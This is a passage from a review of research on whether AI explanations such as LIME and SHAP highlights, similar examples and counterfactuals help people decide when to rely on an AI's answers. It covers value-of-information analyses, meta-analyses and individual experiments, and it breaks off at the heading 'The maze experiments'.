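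One example is a decision about whether to do a biopsy. Doing one on a sick patient scores 1, doing one on a healthy patient scores 0, and doing none scores 0.5. With real chest X-rays, the ideal user gained about 0.12 over acting on the base rate alone, an improvement of roughly a quarter, so there was room for explanations to help. On their own, similar past cases gave more information than LIME or SHAP, but all three gave far less than the X-rays, so a doctor who read only the explanation would miss most of the useful information.

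Guo and colleagues apply these quantities to published experiments, with results that differ by task. In a part of Bansal and colleagues' study where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues conclude that the calculation would have predicted this failure.

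In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, people without explanations captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 points and similar reviews raised it by 8, but randomly highlighted words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights give no information about whether a review is genuine. They did make people accept more of the AI's answers, which was enough to raise accuracy because the AI was much better than its users. The behavioural value should therefore be reported with its split into two losses.

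### Information that people leave unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure information that people's decisions fail to reflect. They compare how well an ideal decision-maker could do with only a record of those decisions and with that record plus one more signal. The difference is how much the signal adds beyond what people's decisions already reflect.

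In data from an earlier study in which more than 5,000 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information, while people's own judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions alone.

The same measure can guide the design of an explanation. The researchers tested this with 421 people, who estimated house prices first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Two of the six facts about each house, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that people couldn't use them. One AI used all six facts, with some noise added, while the other used only the four that people could read. Both AIs were off by about 14% on average, but the one with six facts could add more to people's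 own guesses.

Averaged over all three displays, the six-fact AI helped people a little more than the four-fact AI, reducing their average error by 6.24 percentage points against 5.96, though the margins of error overlap. The display made a clearer difference. With the six-fact AI, a standard SHAP explanation did no better than the bare estimate (5.88 points against 5.96), but error fell by 6.94 points when the display also highlighted the facts through which the AI added most to people's own estimates. With the four-fact AI, the same highlighting reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that AI's average over the three displays.

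The gain of about one point is modest, and the experimenters had planted the missing information themselves. They present the experiment as a proof of concept. But its result agrees with the 60/40 example, since telling people what information the AI had that they lacked was more useful than describing how the AI reached its number.

### People who do not reason like the benchmark

Guo and colleagues' benchmark is the performance of an ideal decision-maker who knows every probability and never errs. They argue that it does not assume people are rational, so it remains valid even though people anchor on first impressions, tire and skim. It is a ceiling that measures how far short people fall. Without it, an experimenter who finds that an explanation added two points can't tell whether that is most of the possible gain or hardly any of it.

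Their work on explanations also describes how people with limited perception or time can benefit from an explanation that is redundant in theory. One kind of user perceives the input imprecisely, and the explanation may be easier to read than the input. Another knows the odds but chooses erratically for lack of time. This user can judge whether the AI's answer is right by, for example, checking whether the highlighted words are the ones that should matter, but that check works only if wrong answers tend to come with odd-looking highlights. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI's record has no basis for such a check and needs to be told directly how likely the answer is to be right.

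The reply is convincing as far as measurement goes, but an upper limit on how much an explanation could help doesn't predict how much it will help. Guo and colleagues concede that explanations may rank differently in use than they do by the information they contain. A general warning that the model is unreliable contains less information about a particular case than a heatmap does, but it may help more if it leads people to rely on their own knowledge.

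Another objection is that explanations serve aims other than one decision, such as helping developers find faults and auditors look for bias. But many of these aims are decisions too. A developer chooses how to change a model, and the changed model's accuracy on new cases measures how good the choice was. Guo and colleagues analyse an audit this way. The auditor must decide whether a model was trained on toxic comments, using explanations that describe patterns in the model's internal activity in plain words. The three most important patterns contained nearly all the useful information, but showing even five patterns raised the auditor's accuracy by only 4 points. The auditor was another language model, so the result is weak evidence about human auditors.

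The philosophy paper *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) extends this calculation by treating an explanation as an act of communication, judged by what the listener knows and by all the decisions the listener faces. An explanation that adds nothing to today's decision may then be worth giving because it improves later ones. An experiment that scores each case separately would miss this benefit.

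The framework's designers state that it applies only to decisions involving a fact that is uncertain at the time and can later be used to score the choice. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want to know why even if the reasons would not change any decision. The value-of-information calculation does not count that wish, so someone may still be owed a display that scores zero, though not because it helps people judge the AI's answers.

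## Pooled results, and differences between people

Value-of-information calculations give an upper limit on what an explanation can add. Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments to estimate what explanations have added in practice. The two that compare AI answers with and without explanations both find a very small average gain.

### A common scale

Experiments differ in their tasks and in how much people's scores vary, so a meta-analysis first converts each result into a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food, people who saw explanations averaged 74% correct, and those who saw only predictions averaged 68%. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the standardised difference is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is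 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The scale can distort comparisons between experiments because it divides each gain by how much scores varied. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues on choosing insulin doses, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 65% to 73%. Scores varied by only about six points, so this gain counts as 1.36. The eight-point gain therefore looks nearly three times as large as a six-point gain in an experiment where scores varied more.

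### Explained answers against bare ones

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) published the first meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They could use nine of 393 articles, all on classification tasks scored by accuracy, with different people in each group. The gain from AI with explanations was 0.59 over no AI and 0.07 over AI predictions alone. The 95% interval for the second comparison ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with a small harm or a modest benefit. The researchers counted confidence scores as explanations, and two comparisons involving them carry a fifth of the weight in the 0.07 estimate.

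The results also varied more between experiments than chance would produce, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. The usual measure, I², is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error, and here it was 57%. The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new experiment of this sort would fall, ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If the true effects follow a bell curve, as the method assumes, explanations would lower accuracy in roughly four settings out of ten. In one of the nine articles, Alufaisan and colleagues showed people the rules behind an AI's predictions of reoffending, and accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60%. The average effect of 0.07 is therefore a poor guide to what any particular explanation will do.

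Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27. Haag included only experiments with right-or-wrong decisions, a control group, and an explanation that people saw while deciding. People given AI support with explanations did better than people with no support by 0.52 standard deviations (4,589 participants), and better than people given AI support without explanations by 0.09 (7,706 participants). If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, which is typical of these experiments, the first gain is about five more right decisions in a hundred and the second is slightly less than one.

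A gain that small is hard to detect in a single experiment. By the standard formula, a comparison of two groups needs about 3,900 participants in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.09. With 100 people in each group, the chance is about 10%. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between individual studies.

Haag repeated the calculation on parts of the data to see how far the result depended on particular studies.

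| Studies included | Gain over AI without explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| All except five outlying results | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| All except those at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Only those at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Only those at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Dropping the five outliers cut I² from 50% to 15%, so those results caused most of the disagreement. Without the four of 33 studies at high risk of bias, the gain was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Studies in the collection were marked down mainly for saying too little about how they assigned people to groups, excluding participants after assignment, or publishing no analysis plan in advance. The estimate's size, which stays between 0.07 and 0.10 after either exclusion, matters more than whether it just reaches or just misses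 statistical significance.

In Haag's comparison with unexplained AI, studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains. In the comparison with no support, the low-risk studies showed the larger gain (0.62 against 0.37), though the difference could be due to chance. The abstract suggests that higher-risk studies report larger gains in general.

The two meta-analyses also treat confidence scores differently. Some of Haag's control groups saw a confidence score next to the AI's answer, while Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations. If confidence scores help people, Haag's figure slightly understates the gain from explanations over the AI's answer alone.

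Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49). The gain over unexplained AI was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for example-based explanations and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do a small amount of harm or good. The data are too thin to rank the types or to show that they work equally well. Haag suspects that what matters is whether the form of an explanation suits the task. For saliency maps alone, the systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reports that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results, while features of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

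### What pooled accuracy leaves out

Both meta-analyses pool accuracy scores, so they cannot show whether people got better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones or became more willing to accept the AI's answers in general. Accepting more answers raises or lowers scores depending on how often the AI is right. Haag could not adjust for the AI's accuracy because many studies did not report it or varied it too little.

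An average near zero can also hide effects that cancel out. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, which both meta-analyses discuss, people looked for toxic comments while an AI highlighted suspicious passages. Their accuracy was within a percentage point of the accuracy of people who saw the AI's prediction without highlights. But the highlights tended to make people miss more toxic comments and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones, which matters if a website considers one of these errors worse than the other.

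Pooling trust instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) pooled 90 studies of whether people trust explainable systems more. But in the experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), as in the hotel-review study, people who trusted the system more accepted more of its correct answers but also abandoned more of their own correct answers. The researchers think explanations increased overreliance partly because people trusted the system more and felt they understood it better.

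### Explanations across different experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The researchers also checked whether explanations or confidence displays were associated with better results.

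| | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| No explanation | 0.65 | −0.21 |
| Confidence shown | 0.59 | −0.12 |
| No confidence shown | 0.66 | −0.29 |

None of these differences was significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to how to divide tasks between people and the AI. The evidence for that advice is weaker than one might expect from the number of experiments. The table compares different experiments, whereas Schemmer and colleagues and Haag compared groups within the same experiment. The experiments with explanations may therefore have differed from the others in their tasks, AI or participants. The table also records only whether there was an explanation, so it treats all explanations alike. Vaccaro and colleagues expect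 the effect of an explanation to depend on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same 74 papers, found that feedback was one such factor. Most of the experiments never told participants after each case whether they had been right. In those that did, the combination of person and AI did relatively better, and when they also provided explanations, the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI alone. This is plausible, because people can learn which kinds of explanation accompany wrong answers only if they find out which answers were wrong. But this again compares different experiments, so something else about the studies with feedback could be responsible.

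No meta-analysis yet compares language-model answers with and without explanations. The nearest is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI and extract the numbers. The latest run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern is the same as before: people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002).

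That result shows that the experiments with explanations had larger gains, but not that the explanations caused them. The comparison group worked without any AI, so the figure combines the benefit of the AI's answer with that of the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent, built on a different company's model, found no wrong numbers in its own sample of 30, though the researchers note that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

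### What online experiments have in common

Most of these results come from online experiments with a similar design. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes two typical ones. Participants recruited through Prolific, a paid research site, did a practice round and then saw eight loan applications or ten job applications, each with an AI's recommendation, a confidence score and an explanation. The base pay was £2.70, plus 12 pence for each right answer in the loan study.

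In such experiments, researchers know the right answers, and because they assign people to displays at random, they can attribute a difference between groups to the display. But the findings are limited by who takes part, how often the AI is wrong, what is at stake and how long the session lasts.

The participants are usually laypeople who have never decided on a loan or assessed a defendant, so they know little that would help them check an explanation that cites, for example, an applicant's credit history. In the 2026 data, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less from AI than other participants did. The 2024 data showed no significant difference, so it isn't clear whether crowdworkers respond differently or whether the researchers who recruit them choose different tasks.

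Experimenters choose how often the AI errs. The loan model was right on 83% of its test cases, but the researchers selected the eight applications so that it was wrong on half of them. As in the hotel-review study, participants' overall accuracy is therefore not what they would achieve with the model at its usual error rate. People who notice that an AI errs half the time may also become more suspicious than ordinary users would.

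Participants who skim all eight loan applications risk at most 96 pence, so they have little reason to spend time checking an explanation. A loan officer has more to lose from a bad decision and might read explanations more carefully. But an officer with a hundred files to get through might read them less carefully, and we cannot learn which from an experiment with small bonuses.

In a short session of eight cases, few people can learn when the system tends to fail, and even fewer can get so used to its explanations that they stop reading them. An explanation that becomes useful after a month of practice would therefore look useless, and one that people read carefully only while it is new would look better than it is.

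### Who benefits

An average also hides differences between people. Researchers have most directly tested need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Some experiments suggest that it also matters for cognitive forcing. In the two online studies, Cau and Spano measured need for cognition with six questionnaire items and divided participants into low and high scorers. They then reanalysed the data of 242 people, some of whom saw feature attributions for the specific case while others saw rules or a summary of how the model works in general.

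When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly, and feature attributions raised those odds by about half compared with the more general explanations. The surprising result came when the AI was wrong and showed low confidence.

| | General explanation | Feature attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% copied the wrong answer | 11% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | about 24% |

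Taken at face value, the table shows that feature attributions protected people who dislike effortful thinking and misled people who enjoy it. But it rests on only 133 decisions, or about 33 per cell if spread evenly. The rise from 17% to 24% would then amount to two or three decisions, and the interaction only just reached significance (p = 0.041). The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the fitted statistical model, which implies that in the job-screening task the group in the first cell copied the wrong answer about 81% of the time. In their earlier analyses of the same two studies, Cau and Spano had found no overall effect of need for cognition on accuracy in the loan task, and no reduction in overreliance in the job task. It is much too early to adapt explanations to users' personalities on this evidence.

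Domain knowledge probably matters more, but the pooled evidence on it is indirect. In the 2024 data, experts and non-experts working with AI both did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by the same 0.23. Whether the person or the AI was better alone made a much larger difference. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54, and when the person was better, the combination beat both by 0.46.

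Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in which the AI was right 73% of the time on every task. On fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with the AI got 69%. Someone who sided with the AI at random in about three-quarters of the disagreements would do equally well, so this result doesn't show that participants could tell when the AI was right. On photographs of birds, people alone got 81% right and people with the AI got 90%. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would give at most 81% on average, so these participants must have recognised many of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. However, the comparison is between different tasks, and people's errors may happen to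 differ more from the AI's on birds.

Knowledge of the AI system itself is harder to assess. Haag wanted to examine AI literacy, meaning how well people understand what AI systems can and cannot do, but most of the pooled studies lacked usable data on it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, participants who scored higher on a test of which features mattered to the system performed better when working with it and also relied on it more. This is a correlation, and people who do well on such tests may be better at the task for other reasons. Participants who were generally more inclined to trust scored higher on most measures of understanding, trust and reliance.

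People's confidence in their own judgement should also affect whether they overrule an AI, but it is only useful if it matches their ability. In Cau and Spano's job-screening study, participants with a high need for cognition reported more confidence but copied the AI's wrong answers no less often than others did.

Detecting a difference in how much explanations help two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Each half has only half the participants, and the comparison combines the uncertainty of both. Detecting a difference of 0.09 takes about 15,500 people.

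## Experiments with feature highlights, examples and counterfactuals

A pooled gain of 0.09 does not show which answers people accepted or why, so it helps to look at individual experiments. Most tested feature attributions or similar past cases, the two most common kinds of explanation in the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Fewer have tested counterfactuals.

### How a program chooses what to highlight

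To explain why a program scored a hotel review as 82% likely to be fake, LIME makes many copies of the review, deletes some words at random from each, and runs the program on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, with one weight per word, and gives more influence to copies that stay close to the original. If the copies without "luxurious" score much lower and those without "breakfast" score about the same, "luxurious" gets a large weight and "breakfast" a weight near zero. The user sees the review with the most heavily weighted words in colour, often red for words that support the answer and blue for words that count against it. When the input is a table of facts, such as a person's age and occupation, the user usually sees a bar for each fact.

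SHAP calculates its weights with the averaging shown in the credit example. Occlusion sensitivity covers one patch of an image at a time, records how much the AI's answer changes, and colours the patches that mattered. An *anchor* is an if-then rule in which a few features almost always determine the AI's answer, whatever the values of the others.

All these methods describe how the program weighs its input, but not what the right answer is or how a good judge would weigh the same input. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) start from this limitation in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*. To catch an error, a person has to compare the program's weights with their own sense of what should matter.

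### Highlights against bare answers

Many early experiments seemed to favour explanations, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the AI in them was usually far better than its users. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review study, for example, people helped by an AI with explanations got 75% right, while the AI alone got 87%.

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of the people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, screened them, and kept about 100 per condition. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school-test questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. In the review tasks, the largest bonuses required more than 90% accuracy, so participants could not earn them by copying the AI. One group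 saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw LIME highlights on the reviews, or a short written argument on the test questions.

On beer reviews, people got 82% right on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Explanations brought no significant gain over the answer and confidence on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, as on the law-school questions, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. One of the researchers also picked highlights by hand, to see whether the quality of LIME's highlights was the problem, but these did not do significantly better. Comparing explanations with an answer and a confidence score is a harder test than comparing them with an answer alone.

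Other experiments do include a group that sees only the AI's predictions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 people judge fifty cases each, predicting either whether a person had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but adding anchor rules did not change how often they followed it. People who saw the rules did not take noticeably longer, which suggests that many of them hardly read the rules. In the reoffending task, ten of the fifty people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI, compared with three of the fifty who also saw rules.

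Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify birds in twelve photographs, using reference pictures of each species and an AI that was right about seven of them. Some participants saw SHAP colouring on the photographs.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 84% | 82% | 89%, confidence shown | 88%, highlights |
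| Reoffending (Alufaisan and colleagues) | 69% | 64% | 64% | 60%, rules |
| Birds (Casolin and colleagues) | 58% | 60% | 67% | 65%, highlights |

None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. The last column is slightly lower in all three experiments, but that could easily happen by chance.

Heatmaps on images have done no better in recent work. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people worked on puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. Without help, they got 24.6% right. With an AI that was right on six puzzles out of ten, they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, depending on the display. Results with an occlusion heatmap did not differ significantly from results with the AI's answer alone. With only twenty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest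 effect.

In a second experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people worked through each puzzle in three steps. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was a heatmap in one half of the session and a written argument in the other. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and accuracy was 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 when people answered alone and 3.61 after they saw the AI's answer, and the explanation raised it to 3.81.

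### When highlights mislead and when they help

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In the experiments of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), people priced apartments with help from a model that used either two facts or eight. The models made some large errors, such as the two-fact model pricing a $649,000 apartment at $1.19 million. People who could see the two-fact model's weights were better at predicting its prices, but people who saw a model's weights corrected its large errors less than people who saw only its price. The experimenters suspected that the extra information distracted them.

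In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged whether used cars cost more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI that was right half the time. About half of them also saw SHAP bars explaining its answers. In the paper's statistical model, explanations make the AI feel more transparent, which directly makes people less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. But feeling that the AI is transparent also raises their trust in its competence and their sense that it is responsible for the outcome, and both of these make such mistakes more likely.

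The direct evidence for this chain is weak. The correlation between seeing explanations and abandoning right answers was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. People also rated transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have rated it highly for that reason.

Highlights sometimes help. In the hotel-review experiment, coloured words made people somewhat more willing to switch to right answers, but not noticeably more willing to accept wrong ones. In Bansal and colleagues' book-review task, highlights raised accuracy by 5% over confidence scores on the cases the AI got wrong. People judged most of those reviews correctly without help. Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make several obvious mistakes, and these participants did report ignoring it the most.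 Accounts of Wang and Yin's experiments differ. Casolin and colleagues say they showed that highlights help people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while Chen and colleagues list them among the studies in which highlights increased overreliance.

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020), highlights made the task less taxing but barely changed accuracy. Highlighting a word does not show a moderator what a comment implies. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) instead showed people a sentence explaining the prejudice behind a remark. On hard toxic examples, expert-written sentences improved results by 7.2% and machine-written ones by 2.4%.

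### Similar cases, with and without their outcomes

Example-based explanations usually show the cases in the AI's training data that are most similar to the new one. To find them, the program turns each case into a list of numbers and picks the cases whose numbers are closest to the new one's. Some systems instead show prototypes, which are typical members of the class the AI has named, so that people can check whether the new case resembles them. In the earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues review, people who caught errors with the help of examples usually did so by noticing that the case and the examples did not match.

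Casolin and colleagues tested unlabelled examples. Some participants saw the two training photographs most similar to the bird in question, and others saw those photographs with SHAP colouring. The table shows what people did when either their first answer or the AI's advice was correct, but not both. The last column applies the formula for *d′* to the group averages, so it is only a rough guide.

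| Display | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up their own right answer when the AI was wrong | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.1% | 11.2% | 0.99 |
| Highlights | 33.1% | 16.3% | 0.55 |
| Two similar photographs | 49.0% | 20.7% | 0.79 |
| Photographs with highlights | 50.4% | 27.3% | 0.61 |

The photographs made people accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With the two photograph displays combined, people gave up right answers significantly more often than when they saw the AI's answer alone. The difference between highlights and the answer alone could be due to chance. No display helped people tell good advice from bad better than the answer alone did.

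Chen and colleagues got the opposite result with examples. Their 26 participants, mostly software engineers, data scientists and researchers, judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 or which of five professions a biography described. Each participant judged sixteen cases alone and then the same sixteen with an AI that was wrong on six. The AI's answers came with LIME highlights for eight cases and with the two most similar training cases for the other eight. Each training case showed both the AI's prediction and the true outcome.

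| | Income | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| People with highlights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with labelled examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |

When people's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 18 of 31 cases with highlights and 14 of 38 with examples. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they corrected themselves in 25 of 35 cases with highlights and 26 of 42 with examples. So people switched more often with highlights, whether the AI was right or wrong, but were better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones with examples.

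Adding up the counts that Chen and colleagues give for each situation shows where the gain came from.

| The AI's record on the two similar cases | Its answer was right | Its answer was wrong | People correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 93 | 33 | 9 of 33 |
| Right on one | 37 | 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Wrong on both | 0 | 23 | 20 of 23 |

When the AI had got both similar cases wrong, its current answer was always wrong too, and people nearly always noticed. Otherwise, they missed about three-quarters of its errors. Much like the amber mark in the invented example, the display picked out a group of answers on which the AI was unreliable. Real users have to see the AI's record on such cases, which an ideal user would already know.

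The outcome labels probably explain much of the conflict between the two experiments. Casolin and colleagues left them out to keep the amount of information equal across displays. Without labels, two photographs of similar birds, usually both of the species the AI had named, support the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. But the experiments also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues asked people to think aloud, which may have made them more careful, and had no group that saw only the AI's prediction. Their sample was small, and 42% of participants said they were experts in machine learning.

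Casolin and colleagues also tested how well people could predict the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, people's predictions were 33.6 percentage points more accurate with good examples than with good highlights. But the same kind of photographs made people worse at rejecting the AI's errors. As with the plates of food, being able to predict the AI's answer did not mean people could tell when it was wrong.

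### Counterfactuals

The copies of the hotel review that LIME makes could also yield a counterfactual: the copy with the fewest deletions among those the program classifies as genuine. That copy may lack only the word "luxurious". For a loan, the search covers changes to the applicant's details, and designers often limit it to things a person can change, such as debts, and exclude age.

A counterfactual lets a person check whether an answer depends on something sensible and how close the decision was. If changing the applicant's postcode would reverse a loan refusal, the loan officer has reason to doubt the refusal. A refusal that an extra €200 of yearly income would overturn deserves more scrutiny than one that would stand even if the applicant's income doubled.

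Like highlights, counterfactuals have the weakness of describing the program rather than the world. A wrong refusal may depend on income just as a right one does. Most cases also have many counterfactuals. For example, paying off €3,000 of debt might reverse a refusal, and so might two more years in the same job. Both counterfactuals would be true, and which one the designer shows affects whether the officer notices anything odd.

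The pooled effect on accuracy was −0.02, with a wide margin of error, so there is no sign that these advantages improve decisions. Bansal and colleagues tested a related idea by highlighting evidence for the AI's second choice as well as its first. Their pilot suggested that this reduced the harm from wrong recommendations but also lost some of the benefit of right ones. They then built an adaptive display that showed evidence for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed with the AI less often in those low-confidence cases, but they still had to solve the law-school questions themselves, and their accuracy did not rise significantly.

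### What people bring to an explanation

Chen and colleagues' recordings show how people came to overrule the AI. Some had a strong opinion about the case before they looked at the explanation. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are well paid and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, such as the number of hours a person worked. People also overruled the AI when they saw signs that it was unreliable on a case, such as its mistakes on two similar cases.

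Highlights interfered with people's own opinions. One participant said the colours led them to scan the pink and blue words instead of reading the biography, and another said the highlights made them think less. In the income task, people shown highlights switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one eight times. In five of these cases, they said that they had no firm view and deferred to the AI. In the other three, they agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of the features. The biography task had ten such cases, and in four the participant accepted the AI's answer despite thinking the highlighted words were meaningless.

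The highlights contained a warning that people did not know to look for. An answer is shaky when the features for and against it nearly balance. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 41 of the AI's 78 wrong answers and only 23 of its 130 right ones. But people overcame the AI's error at almost the same rate with the warning (9 of 41 cases) as without it (7 of 37). They rarely mentioned the balance of weights when thinking aloud, but they needed no training to understand that the AI had just got two similar cases wrong.

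Disagreeing with an explanation can also lead people to wrong answers. When shown highlights, a few participants abandoned a correct answer that the AI had also given, mostly because they objected to the weight it gave some feature. A model can give a feature an odd weight and still get the case right, so disagreement with the details is an unreliable sign of an error. It is most reliable when people know the subject well, as they did with book reviews.

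### Teaching people where the AI fails

Explanations can also be used to teach people about the AI before they use it. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tested whether lessons from explanations carry over to new cases. Participants edited texts to lower a model's confidence in its answer, first with highlights and then without. When the model was a simple one that adds up a weight for each word, seeing the weights during practice helped them later. When it was BERT, a neural network for text, highlights for individual answers did not help, but a single list of word weights describing its overall behavior did. The list came from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. The experiment measured how well people could manipulate the model, not how well they judged its advice.

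Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn an AI's error boundary, the conditions under which it fails. Participants inspected objects on a simulated production line and could learn from experience when the AI's advice was bad. They did better with the AI when its failures could be described by a short rule and when it consistently failed where the rule applied. Learning was harder when they had to track more features. A slightly less accurate AI with predictable errors may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one whose errors seem random.

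People can also learn when to rely on a system from chosen examples, instead of waiting for errors to turn up. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) selected practice questions to show where a question-answering system was reliable and where it was not. Participants worked through them and wrote their own guidelines. Those who drew the right lessons did better afterwards, though they may already have been better at the task.

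Cabrera and colleagues told people how the AI performed on particular groups of cases, instead of having them practise. They tested these descriptions with 225 people, on satellite images as well as the fake reviews and bird photographs. The descriptions could raise accuracy by helping people recognise the AI's failures and by leading them to follow it more on the groups where it was more accurate than they were.

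Comparisons with highlights are indirect because the tasks and participants differ. But the descriptions told people how often the AI was right on groups of similar cases. The labelled examples gave this kind of information one case at a time, and highlights mostly failed to give it. Someone has to find the groups before they can be described, and the descriptions can go out of date. If a developer retrains a bird classifier so that it no longer confuses two species of gull, users who learned to overrule it on gulls will start rejecting correct answers.

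## Experiments that change the effort of checking

Telling people where an AI tends to fail saves them some of the work of checking its answers one by one. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the time and effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. On this view, overreliance is often a choice, and an explanation reduces it only by making checking easier.

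### What a check is worth

In this model, a person who sees an AI's answer can accept it or engage with the task, either by solving it alone or by checking the answer. People pick whichever seems to offer more for the effort. Suppose a right decision pays 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting every answer earns 8 cents per case on average. If checking always catches and corrects the errors, it earns 10 cents, so it pays only if the person values the effort at less than 2 cents. In general, with AI accuracy *a*, reward *b* and verification cost *k*, checking pays when

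*k* < (1 − *a*) × *b*

If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit falls to a tenth of a cent. People therefore have less reason to check a more accurate system, and the few errors it still makes are likely to go unnoticed.

An explanation can lower *k*, but Vasconcelos and colleagues think explanations rarely did so in earlier experiments. Following the AI's argument about a law-school question takes about as much effort as answering the question, and adding up a list of ingredients takes about as much as judging the photograph of the meal. The model predicts no change in overreliance in such cases, but a fall when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

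### The maze experiments

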